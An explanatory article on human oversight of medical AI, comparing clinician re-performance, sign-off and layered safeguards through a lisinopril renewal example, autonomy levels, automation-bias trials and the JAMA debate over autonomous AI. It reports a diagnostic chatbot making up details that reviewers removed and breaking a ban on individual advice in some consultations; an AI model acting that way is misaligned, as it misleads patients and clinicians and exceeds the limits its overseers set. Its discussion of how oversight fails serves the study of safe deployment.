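# Human oversight of AI in medicine: repeating the AI's work or relying on layered safeguards

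## What it means to oversee an AI that acts in patient care

Human oversight of medical AI means that people monitor what a system produces and, when needed, correct it, override it or switch it off to keep it from harming patients. With most medical software, a clinician has read a recommendation and then decided what to do. Some systems now carry out the clinical step themselves, such as renewing a prescription, adjusting an insulin dose or reading a screening image, and there is no agreement on who must review each step or when.

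According to *Clinician in the loop* (2026), a BMJ analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they are used. The analysis calls this a flawed solution. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He would rely far less on individual clinicians and instead have developers test the AI as an independent tool and experts audit random samples once it is in use.

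### One renewal, handled three ways

A 58-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for four years. Her refills have run out, and she asks for another ninety-day supply. She has also started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and the two drugs together can strain the kidneys. She bought the ibuprofen at a supermarket, so it isn't in her medical records.

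Suppose first that an AI interviews her and proposes a renewal. A physician then asks about her symptoms and other medicines, takes her blood pressure, looks up her kidney and potassium results, decides whether to renew, and compares that decision with the AI's. This is re-performance, in which a clinician repeats the AI's task from the patient or the original data and compares the results. The physician has a fair chance of discovering the ibuprofen by talking to the patient instead of relying on the AI's account, but the process takes about as long as it would without the AI.

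Now suppose the physician only reads the proposal on a screen, which lists lisinopril at the same dose for ninety days and no side effects. In this kind of oversight, called sign-off, the physician approves, edits or rejects the proposal before it takes effect, without redoing the work. The physician may well notice a wrong dose, but will not notice the ibuprofen if the AI never asked about it.

In the last version, the AI renews the prescription itself, within limits. Utah began a pilot of this kind with the company Doctronic in January 2026, and KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes the steps. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her prescriptions and medical history, and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then sends the renewal to a local pharmacy, or transfers the patient if the request needs more attention. Other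 checks can include a list of which drugs qualify, a pharmacist who sees the order before handing over the tablets, and physicians who read a sample of renewals afterwards. Layered oversight consists of several partial checks like these before, during and after an AI action, none of which repeats the whole task. The ibuprofen might come up when the chatbot asks about other medicines, or at the pharmacy counter, or not at all.

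Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raised the usual objection to this last version in the Straight Arrow News article *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Patients who come in for a renewal mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician works out whether the drug is the cause. He has a point, but that check depends on a conversation with the patient. A physician who signs off forty proposals from a screen does not have that conversation either, so the objection applies to sign-off nearly as much as to the AI acting alone.

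### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, no AI output takes effect until a person has approved it. The term unhelpfully covers both re-performance and sign-off, which catch different errors and take very different amounts of time. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it, handles exceptions and can stop it. A physician who watches a dashboard of completed renewals and takes the patients the chatbot hands over is on the loop. Layered oversight often includes such a person, but it also has safeguards that need no live monitoring, such as the list of permitted drugs.

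An autonomous action is one that takes effect without a clinician's approval of that particular case, though other people may still supervise it closely. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, similarly counts a system as autonomous when no human is required to review its output before clinical action is taken on it.

In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls human in the loop a concept that is "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output. The governance loop covers decisions about which tools go into use and on what evidence. In the learning loop, someone watches for falling performance and manages updates. AMIA holds that having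 a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has so little information at that point.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, add a further category, the human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system. Their clinical examples show how easily such labels overlap, since the human in command and the human in the loop both sign off on the AI's output. In the first example, the human in command is a researcher who reviews an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects them. In the second, the human in the loop is a researcher who reviews an AI's choice of trial participants and confirms it. Press reports on the Utah pilot have also described its oversight inconsistently. Straight Arrow News wrote of renewals "without human oversight", while KSL reported that physicians were reviewing every order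 in the initial phase.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more firmly, as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene when needed. Its test is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, not whether someone looked at each case. The paper also distinguishes types of oversight by timescale. Real-time oversight includes a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together, as when a developer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Sign-off is only real-time oversight, so a clinic that relied on it alone could correct one renewal after another and never learn that all the errors had the same source.

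### The autonomy gradient

The words above describe what people do. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), November 2026) proposes a gradient of five levels for how much the AI may do. The levels would apply to the lisinopril renewal as follows.

- **A0, informational support:** the system displays the patient's blood-pressure readings and the date of her last kidney test.
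- **A1, advisory decision support:** it recommends a ninety-day renewal, and the physician writes the prescription.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it prepares the complete order, which goes to the pharmacy once the physician has confirmed it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it sends the order itself, provided that the patient and the drug fall within limits the clinic set beforehand.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** it runs her blood-pressure treatment over months, changing doses and ordering tests as results arrive.

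Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, rather than to a product. A chatbot like the one above may explain a side effect (A0), suggest a lower dose (A1), draft a renewal for a new patient (A2) and renew a stable patient's tablets unaided (A3). A single level would be wrong for most of what it does. The workflow matters too, because a clinic can move an order from A2 to A3 by removing one confirmation step, without changing the model.

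Others have arrived at similar schemes. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes letting one tool handle some patient cases by itself and only support the clinician on the rest, and applies the idea to a tool for examining tissue samples. For kidney medicine, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* calls for explicit thresholds to separate actions an agent may take automatically, actions that need a clinician's confirmation, and actions it must leave to a clinician. Abu Dhabi's health regulator has taken the same approach in its AI Clinician Framework, which ties an AI system's competence to the specific clinical activities it would perform, according to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026).

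The level in Liu and Liu's scheme depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises it for each case. At A2, the AI begins to prepare actions that are ready to run, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each one before release. A clinician therefore still decides on every proposal before it can affect the patient, as at the lower levels. From A3 on, people instead approve a class of cases in advance, and the AI decides which patients belong to it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, which numbers its levels differently, also places its critical transition where advisory support becomes delegated execution.

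A2 requires informed authorisation, which is a demanding standard. If a physician approves two hundred renewals in ten minutes, the workflow diagram shows A2, but it is hard to say that each approval was informed. In practice the clinic is running something close to A3, probably without the drug limits, sampling and stop rules it would want if it had chosen A3 openly. The gradient records who holds authority, but not how carefully anyone checked.

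Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks, and they do not present the upper levels as a goal. They propose that a clinic withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justify it are not met. They also want each deployment to have a written "automation scope of practice" that records what the AI may do and under what conditions. Their article is a viewpoint and does not establish that delegated action is safe. Nobody has yet shown that independent raters would put the same system at the same level.

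### How medicine already supervises people

Physicians routinely delegate work without repeating it. Residents, physicians in specialist training, see patients, write orders and report to an attending physician, who has final responsibility but does not repeat every examination. The body that accredits US residency programmes recognises direct supervision, where the supervisor is present; indirect supervision, where the supervisor is within reach; and a looser form, where the supervisor reviews the care afterwards. Residents move towards the looser forms as they show that they can manage.

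Nurses working under standing orders treat patients without a physician deciding each case. A physician signs a protocol once, such as one allowing influenza vaccination for any adult without listed contraindications, and the nurse applies it to each patient who comes in. Many clinics let nurses renew long-term medicines this way, so the lisinopril renewal is less novel than it sounds. Nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe, and in some US states they need a written agreement with a physician, who may have to review a share of their charts afterward.

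A supervisor in medicine commonly approves a person or a protocol, stays available for hard cases and reviews a sample of the work. A3 has the same form. The idea that authority should grow with evidence also carries over to AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for AI agents on October 13, and Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The same principle applies to residents. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) sets out stages for extending an AI's authority: a system first flags discrepancies, then makes recommendations that humans review in full, and, after convincing evidence of safe behaviour, acts within narrow boundaries under continued supervision.

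The comparison is weaker than it looks because supervisors usually know less about an AI than about a nurse or a resident. A nurse who applies a vaccine protocol has years of training beyond it. If the patient is grey and short of breath, the nurse will notice, even if breathlessness is not on the form. The nurse's licence is evidence of that wider competence. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that renewing stable medicines carries less risk than diagnosis, but points out that prescribing authority has until now required years of education, supervised training, standardised testing and a licence. An AI may pass a test on renewals without giving its supervisors any reason to trust it with even closely related tasks. Attending physicians were also once residents and know roughly where residents go wrong, but few clinicians have a similar sense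 of where a model will go wrong.

Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefit company, notes that pharmacists have sought authority for similar functions for years without success in the legislatures. It asks whether AI is being allowed to make decisions that other qualified professionals may not.

AI can also handle far more cases than a person. A nurse who handles forty renewals a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes one error every twenty-five working days. A system with the same error rate and ten thousand renewals a day makes ten errors daily, and a physician who reviews five per cent of its work has five hundred charts to read each day. In the interviews behind *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), one participant said that if AI wrote patient histories straight into permanent records without oversight, its mistakes would severely affect lives once there were enough patients.

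An AI's errors also spread differently, because one nurse's blind spot affects only that nurse's patients, while a model repeats its flaw in every case it handles. If the renewal chatbot never asks about supermarket painkillers, it misses them for everyone. The Regulatory Review's account of Price's work describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings rather than of the disease. But a flaw that repeats thousands of times leaves a pattern that an audit can find, and one correction then reaches every later patient, whereas no hospital can retrain all its residents overnight.

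### Two questions

A fair test of whether layered oversight is safe enough compares it with what clinicians manage in practice, including hurried sign-off, rather than with a physician who never misses anything. The test requires each check's catch rate, which is the share of errors reaching it that it stops. It also requires knowing whether the checks fail together, since a wrong medication list can mislead the chatbot, the pharmacist and the auditor. Predictions about AI's performance cannot settle what a clinic should delegate this year, though some would say that the clinician adds little anyway. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports a JAMA viewpoint predicting that AI alone will probably outperform physicians working with AI on cognitive tasks. The viewpoint's authors include a digital-health chief executive and a venture investor.

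In some tasks, humans cannot approve every step. An automated insulin pump, for example, changes its delivery every few minutes, day and night. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues more generally that humans cannot approve each action in long chains, and proposes placing human decisions at points chosen according to risk and reversibility. Layered oversight still reduces the time saved, because monitoring, handed-over cases and audits also take hours. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse expected automatic coordination to relieve staff of a lot of organisational work, but would still want to know what the system had done.

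## When a clinician checks every AI output

Regulators most often recommend that a clinician approve each AI output before it takes effect. How well this protects patients depends on what the reviewer sees, whether any of it comes from a source other than the AI, how long the review takes, and what the reviewer can change.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

A physician who repeats the AI's work gains independent information, while one who only signs off sees just what the AI has written. Software can narrow this gap by also showing the material behind the AI's conclusions. Google researchers, working with ten outpatient physicians, designed an unusually full version of such a review screen for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental chatbot that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic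 AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the screen, which shows the patient's main complaint, the full chat transcript, a structured clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The reviewer can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

A transcript lets a reviewer correct some of the AI's mistakes. In one case AMIE's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, which led it to rate gallbladder inflammation as less likely. If the patient had typed it, a physician who read the chat could add it to the note. But a transcript contains no answers to questions that nobody asked. For each scenario in the study, examiners had listed ten warning signs worth asking about, and AMIE covered 64.2 per cent of them, more than the human interviewers did. A good clinician would not ask about all ten, but the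 reviewer knew nothing about the rest and had no quick way to ask. Reviewers said afterwards that the system gave them too little flexibility to contact the patient directly. This was careful sign-off, with much better material than a bare summary, but the reviewer's information still depended on AMIE's questions.

The timing of the check also affects what a reviewer can do. At the telehealth platform Alan Health, a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The physician can therefore ask a question that Mo missed while the patient is still there. But as Vedadi and colleagues point out, reviewing every reply means the service can grow only as fast as its supply of available physicians.

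### Google's trial of delayed sign-off

Vedadi and colleagues designed a guardrailed version of AMIE so that the physician can review the case later instead of taking part in the live conversation. The system takes the patient's history but gives no diagnosis or recommendation for that patient until a physician has signed off. A second AI agent checks each reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contains individual advice.

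The researchers tested this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each actor played the same scenario three times by text chat, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers could not give advice, and they wrote the same kinds of note and message. Twenty experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the work before and after the reviewers' edits.

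AMIE put the correct condition first in 81.7 per cent of scenarios, against 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 per cent for the early-career physicians. Raters scored the overall package, after review, favourably in 68.3, 43.3 and 35.0 per cent of cases respectively. AMIE followed the ban on individual advice in 90.0 per cent of its consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison probably overstates AMIE's advantage, because the clinicians had not been trained for the unusual task of interviewing by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of how these professions perform in practice.

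The reviewers improved AMIE's work less than one might expect. They accepted 93.3 per cent of its messages, with or without edits. Across all three groups, they thought about 40 per cent of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes. Yet the raters found that editing improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7 per cent of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7 per cent. The reviewers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 20 per cent of scenarios, perhaps because weaker drafts leave more to fix. In AMIE's treatment plans, the edits tended to improve the follow-up advice and worsen the choice of tests.

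The review may still have been useful. Reviewers consistently removed details that AMIE had made up, and removing one dangerous sentence may barely change an average quality score. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note is for. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial did not measure what share of errors reviewers catch. No physician interviewed the patients again, so the trial also cannot compare signing off on the AI's work with redoing it. The researchers were all employees of Google's parent company, which funded the work.

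Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60 per cent of the time that physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. No group in this trial did full consultations, so the time saved is an estimate based on comparing the two studies. The reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

To measure what share of AI errors clinicians catch, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors. Most of these experiments were designed to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

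*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent in the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

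The average understates the damage from bad advice because it includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done with none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its level without AI.

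*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, about 80 per cent of readings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, only 19.8 per cent of readings by inexperienced radiologists were correct, compared with 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. If each correct reading counts as a caught error, the radiologists caught between about a fifth and just under half of the wrong suggestions, depending on their experience.

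These radiologists had the original image in front of them, but their judgement was not independent because they had seen the AI's answer before forming it. Re-performance therefore offers its full protection only if the clinician reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's. Opening the scan to confirm the AI's answer is much closer to sign-off, even if the protocol labels it re-performance.

A recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared clinicians who received an AI's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who received it afterwards. Both groups beat colleagues who used conventional resources, by 9.9 and 6.8 points respectively, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. This does not necessarily count against the advice above, because the trial measured average accuracy, whereas a checker is there to catch the AI's errors. When an AI is usually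 right, seeing its answer early helps in most cases, and those gains can hide extra failures in the few cases where it is wrong. The best order for catching errors may therefore differ from the best order for average accuracy.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's decision, a popular remedy for automation bias, does not reliably reduce it and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to the review, and those are the outputs that most need a second look.

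A reviewer who approves wrong AI outputs can also distrust correct ones. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented a randomised study of 227 radiologists at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. An AI model read chest X-rays better than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Giving the radiologists its readings did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave those readings too little weight.

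The experiments above all tested AI that was often wrong. The researchers in Pakistan planted errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of the 40 that counted. A clinic would quickly switch off a renewal system that made errors that often. Suppose instead that one proposal in 200 is wrong and a physician reads 40 a day. The physician would see about one error per working week and approve every other proposal. Psychologists who study visual search, for example in baggage screening, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. None of the medical experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from them how far a physician's catch rate would fall. Physicians may well catch a smaller share of errors from a good system in daily use than they did in these experiments.

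### The claim that a checker makes a better AI worse

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They write that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better at a task, they argue, a human who corrects it will probably make the results worse. Emanuel explained in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that if an AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a physician has very little to correct and is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one by intervening.

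Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two factors that the authors think will make this worse. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, which researchers have already documented among endoscopists who work with AI.

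Two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with health-care holdings, and that JAMA's press release described the essay as a peer-reviewed study when it is an opinion piece. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses that he has invested in a company his son co-founded, whose physicians oversee AI assistants. A company like that would save on physicians' pay if supervision became unnecessary. None of this makes the argument wrong, and most of the evidence comes from other people's studies.

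The main evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but did better than both when the people were better (g = 0.46). Two experiments with the same design illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, unlike people who are bad at it.

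So the average result supports Emanuel. But it comes from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and results varied enormously between experiments. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, so many of the others may have been on unrelated subjects such as hotel reviews. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same papers and found that most experimenters never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Combinations of humans and AI did somewhat better where participants got that feedback, though the evidence for the difference was tentative. A physician who signs off renewals usually gets no such feedback either, so this criticism of the experiments does less to defend clinician review than it seems to.

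The second piece of evidence, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, supports a weaker claim. Medical Economics quotes it as finding that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. That would make the physician redundant for accuracy, but not harmful. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, summarising the same review, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. It also reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

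Individual trials of large language models also show a loss, but its size varies a good deal. The table gives results from three randomised studies, as listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five written cases (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
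| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

People who cite the essay tend to quote the first row, where adding a physician appears to lower the score by 16 points. In the second row, the drop is less than one point. The physicians in the first study could use a chatbot as they pleased and wrote their own diagnoses rather than checking a finished answer, so part of the gap may reflect how they questioned the chatbot.

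A fourth trial, of a system called MIRA, is relevant only to the premise that AI can beat physicians. *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes MIRA as an agent that could ask for the history and examination results and order tests, scans, drugs and procedures. The researchers ran it on old emergency department cases inside a simulated hospital record system. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that in a direct comparison on 311 of these cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8 per cent and that of ten physicians was 78.1 per cent. The patients' side of the conversation came from discharge summaries, which were written after the hospital had reached a diagnosis. The table of results lists no group in which a physician reviewed MIRA's orders, so the trial can't show whether a reviewer would have helped or hurt.

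epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes two further weaknesses. The authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that nearly all of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but much of their own evidence also comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Their argument therefore does not yet apply to screening images, one of the places where autonomous AI is closest to routine use.

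### A reviewer who can only say no

Nearly all of these experiments studied joint decisions, in which a person saw the AI's answer and then gave the final answer. That person could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the human made the final decision in this way. A reviewer with only a veto can reject a sound renewal but cannot replace it with a wrong prescription, so the harm from a mistaken rejection depends on what happens to the patient next.

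Suppose an AI handles 10,000 renewals. The reviewer stops half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the sound ones. At clinic A, the reviewer personally decides each stopped case and gets one in ten wrong. At clinic B, a stopped renewal waits until someone has checked the suspected fault with the patient or the records, and goes ahead if they find none. These invented figures illustrate how the two arrangements' results diverge as the AI improves.

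| | AI wrong in 1% of renewals | AI wrong in 0.1% of renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no reviewer | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer stops | 50 | 5 |
| Sound renewals the reviewer stops | 198 | 200 |
| Errors left at clinic A | about 75 | about 25 |
| Errors left at clinic B | 50 | 5 |

With the weaker AI, both clinics do better than they would without a reviewer. With the stronger one, clinic A ends up with more than twice as many errors as the AI would have made alone, which is Emanuel's point. To break even, its reviewer would have to stop no more than about 45 of the 9,990 sound renewals. Clinic B still halves the number of errors, but 200 patients wait for tablets they should have had at once, and a gap in blood-pressure treatment can do harm. Clinic B also has to re-check 205 cases properly, and the table is based on the generous assumption that it gets every one of them right.

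The meta-analysis therefore provides plenty of evidence about reviewers who overwrite an AI's output, but little about reviewers who block it and send the case for a fresh look. The AMIE trial partly fits this reading. Reviewers there declined to send the AI's message in only 6.7 per cent of scenarios, and the drop in diagnostic scores came from their edits. However, those edits also improved the follow-up advice, and that benefit would be lost if reviewers could no longer edit.

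Editing AI output seems to work better when the output is text. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a single-centre study, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care. They preferred AI drafts revised by a physician to text from either the AI or a physician alone. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found losses when people and AI chose between fixed options, as in a renewal, and a small, statistically uncertain gain when they created content.

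### Better scores and better care

The AMA answered the essay within days. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians must stay in the loop because medicine means delivering health care to people. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model in an emergency room. On LinkedIn, according to The Medical Republic, he conceded that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but wrote that "medicine is not a collection of tasks." That may well be true, but it does not settle whether a physician should approve every renewal, because a physician can be indispensable to a frightened patient and still be bad at catching prescription errors.

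Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicts by contrast in a recent book that the best care will come from physicians with AI, and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The JAMA paper quotes this view in order to reject it. In an interview for KFF's *AI* (2026), Wachter discussed whether the physician of the future will be a curator rather than a diagnostician. The trials above give his prediction only patchy support so far, but they mostly tested physicians who had just been given a chatbot. Physicians with proper training and tools for the curator's role might do better.

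In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji criticises the evidence on both sides. He draws on decades of work on health-care quality, in which hospitals improved measurable steps of care but often found that patients were no better off. Most of the studies in the JAMA essay measure steps of this kind, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and many use simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, published in *Nature Medicine*, of a decision-support system built on a language model. Clinicians who had the system documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but it made no difference to treatment failure, the trial's main measure of how patients fared.

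The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone, so it does not refute Emanuel. If anything, it is a bigger problem for Wachter, since pairing physicians with AI did not improve outcomes. Ranji's warning also applies to oversight, since a clinic could have a physician read every AI output without knowing whether any patient was safer. Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real care, and blames the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment.

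### When review becomes a formality

Well before the JAMA essay, Wachter and others had criticised nominal review without wanting to remove the clinician. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe and suggested ways to design systems that support that vigilance. This is compatible with Wachter's faith in AI-aided physicians, since physicians could do good work with AI and still be bad at monitoring it.

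Price, the legal scholar who doubts that clinicians have the time or expertise to check AI, advises hospitals that still ask them to do so to give them a clear and limited role, with training and continued support, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of his article. A limited role might mean asking the physician to check only the kidney results and other medicines before a lisinopril renewal, instead of confirming vaguely that everything looks fine. Price also notes that small and poorly funded hospitals, which cannot test AI themselves, rely most on individual clinicians, who are likely to be the most rushed.

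In a June 2026 Lancet essay quoted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, arguing that human review often shrinks to cursory approval under time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. They argue that such oversight reassures people without protecting them, and lets institutions place responsibility on an individual clinician. It may also miss harms to particular groups of patients, which are hard to see one case at a time. They think it unrealistic to assume that a human will always be available in many poorer countries, where each clinician has a very large number of patients. They would give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and would shift liability to the organisations that build and deploy them.

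In Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. For the lisinopril renewal, the physician would need to know that the chatbot never asks about supermarket painkillers, and would need enough time to open the laboratory results. The physician has authority if they can reject a proposal without a manager complaining about slow work, and can intervene if the order waits for approval and there is a telephone number for the patient. Ten minutes is not enough time to assess two hundred renewals, however conscientious the physician is.

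The four conditions are necessary but do not look sufficient. The physicians in the Pakistani trial came close to meeting them all. They had taken a course on the strengths and weaknesses of language models, had about twelve minutes for each case, and were free to ignore ChatGPT. Wrong advice still lowered their scores. A clinic that relies on sign-off would therefore need to occasionally insert known errors into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

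## Clinical pathways and limits set in advance

A clinical pathway is a written protocol that sets out which patients qualify, what is done for them and when to stop. Physicians make the hard decisions when they write the protocol rather than for each patient, so they can consult the guidelines without patients waiting. Staff or software then only have to work out whether a patient fits. The lisinopril renewal could follow a pathway like this illustrative one.

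| Element | Lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Same dose for at least a year; blood pressure measured in the past six months; kidney and potassium tests in the past twelve |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy; past swelling of the face or throat on the drug; regular use of ibuprofen or similar painkillers |
| Permitted action | Renew for ninety days |
| Dose bounds | Current dose only |
| Stopping conditions | High potassium; new fainting or dizziness; upper blood-pressure reading above 160 |
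| Review dates | Patient sees a clinician after four renewals; clinic revises the pathway every year |

Ibuprofen is now an exclusion, so the chatbot has to ask every patient about it. Someone needed to think of it only once.

Pathways catch some kinds of error much more reliably than others. Ordinary software can stop practically every dose above a written maximum, as reliably on the ten-thousandth case as on the first, but it misses errors that no written limit covers.

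### Insulin titration, step by step

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject a long-acting insulin, called basal insulin, once a day. They start on a low dose and adjust it in small steps, a process called titration, until their blood sugar before breakfast reaches a target. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much causes low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can make a person confused or unconscious.

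Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) write in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that insulin titration works best with frequent dose changes, but that US clinics typically adjust doses only at visits every three to six months. They cite several studies in which patients safely adjusted their own doses, though patients who do this need continuing education and monitoring.

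UpDoc, a prescription phone app, automates this kind of rule. The following example is based on the app's functions as described in the FDA's clearance summary (2025), but the doses and readings are made up. A clinician uses a web portal to enter a plan for a man with type 2 diabetes: 20 units of insulin every evening, a glucose target of 80 to 130 mg/dL before breakfast, a 10 per cent dose increase every three days while his average is above the target, and a maximum dose of 40 units. The clinician also sets how the app should respond to low readings, high readings and particular symptoms.

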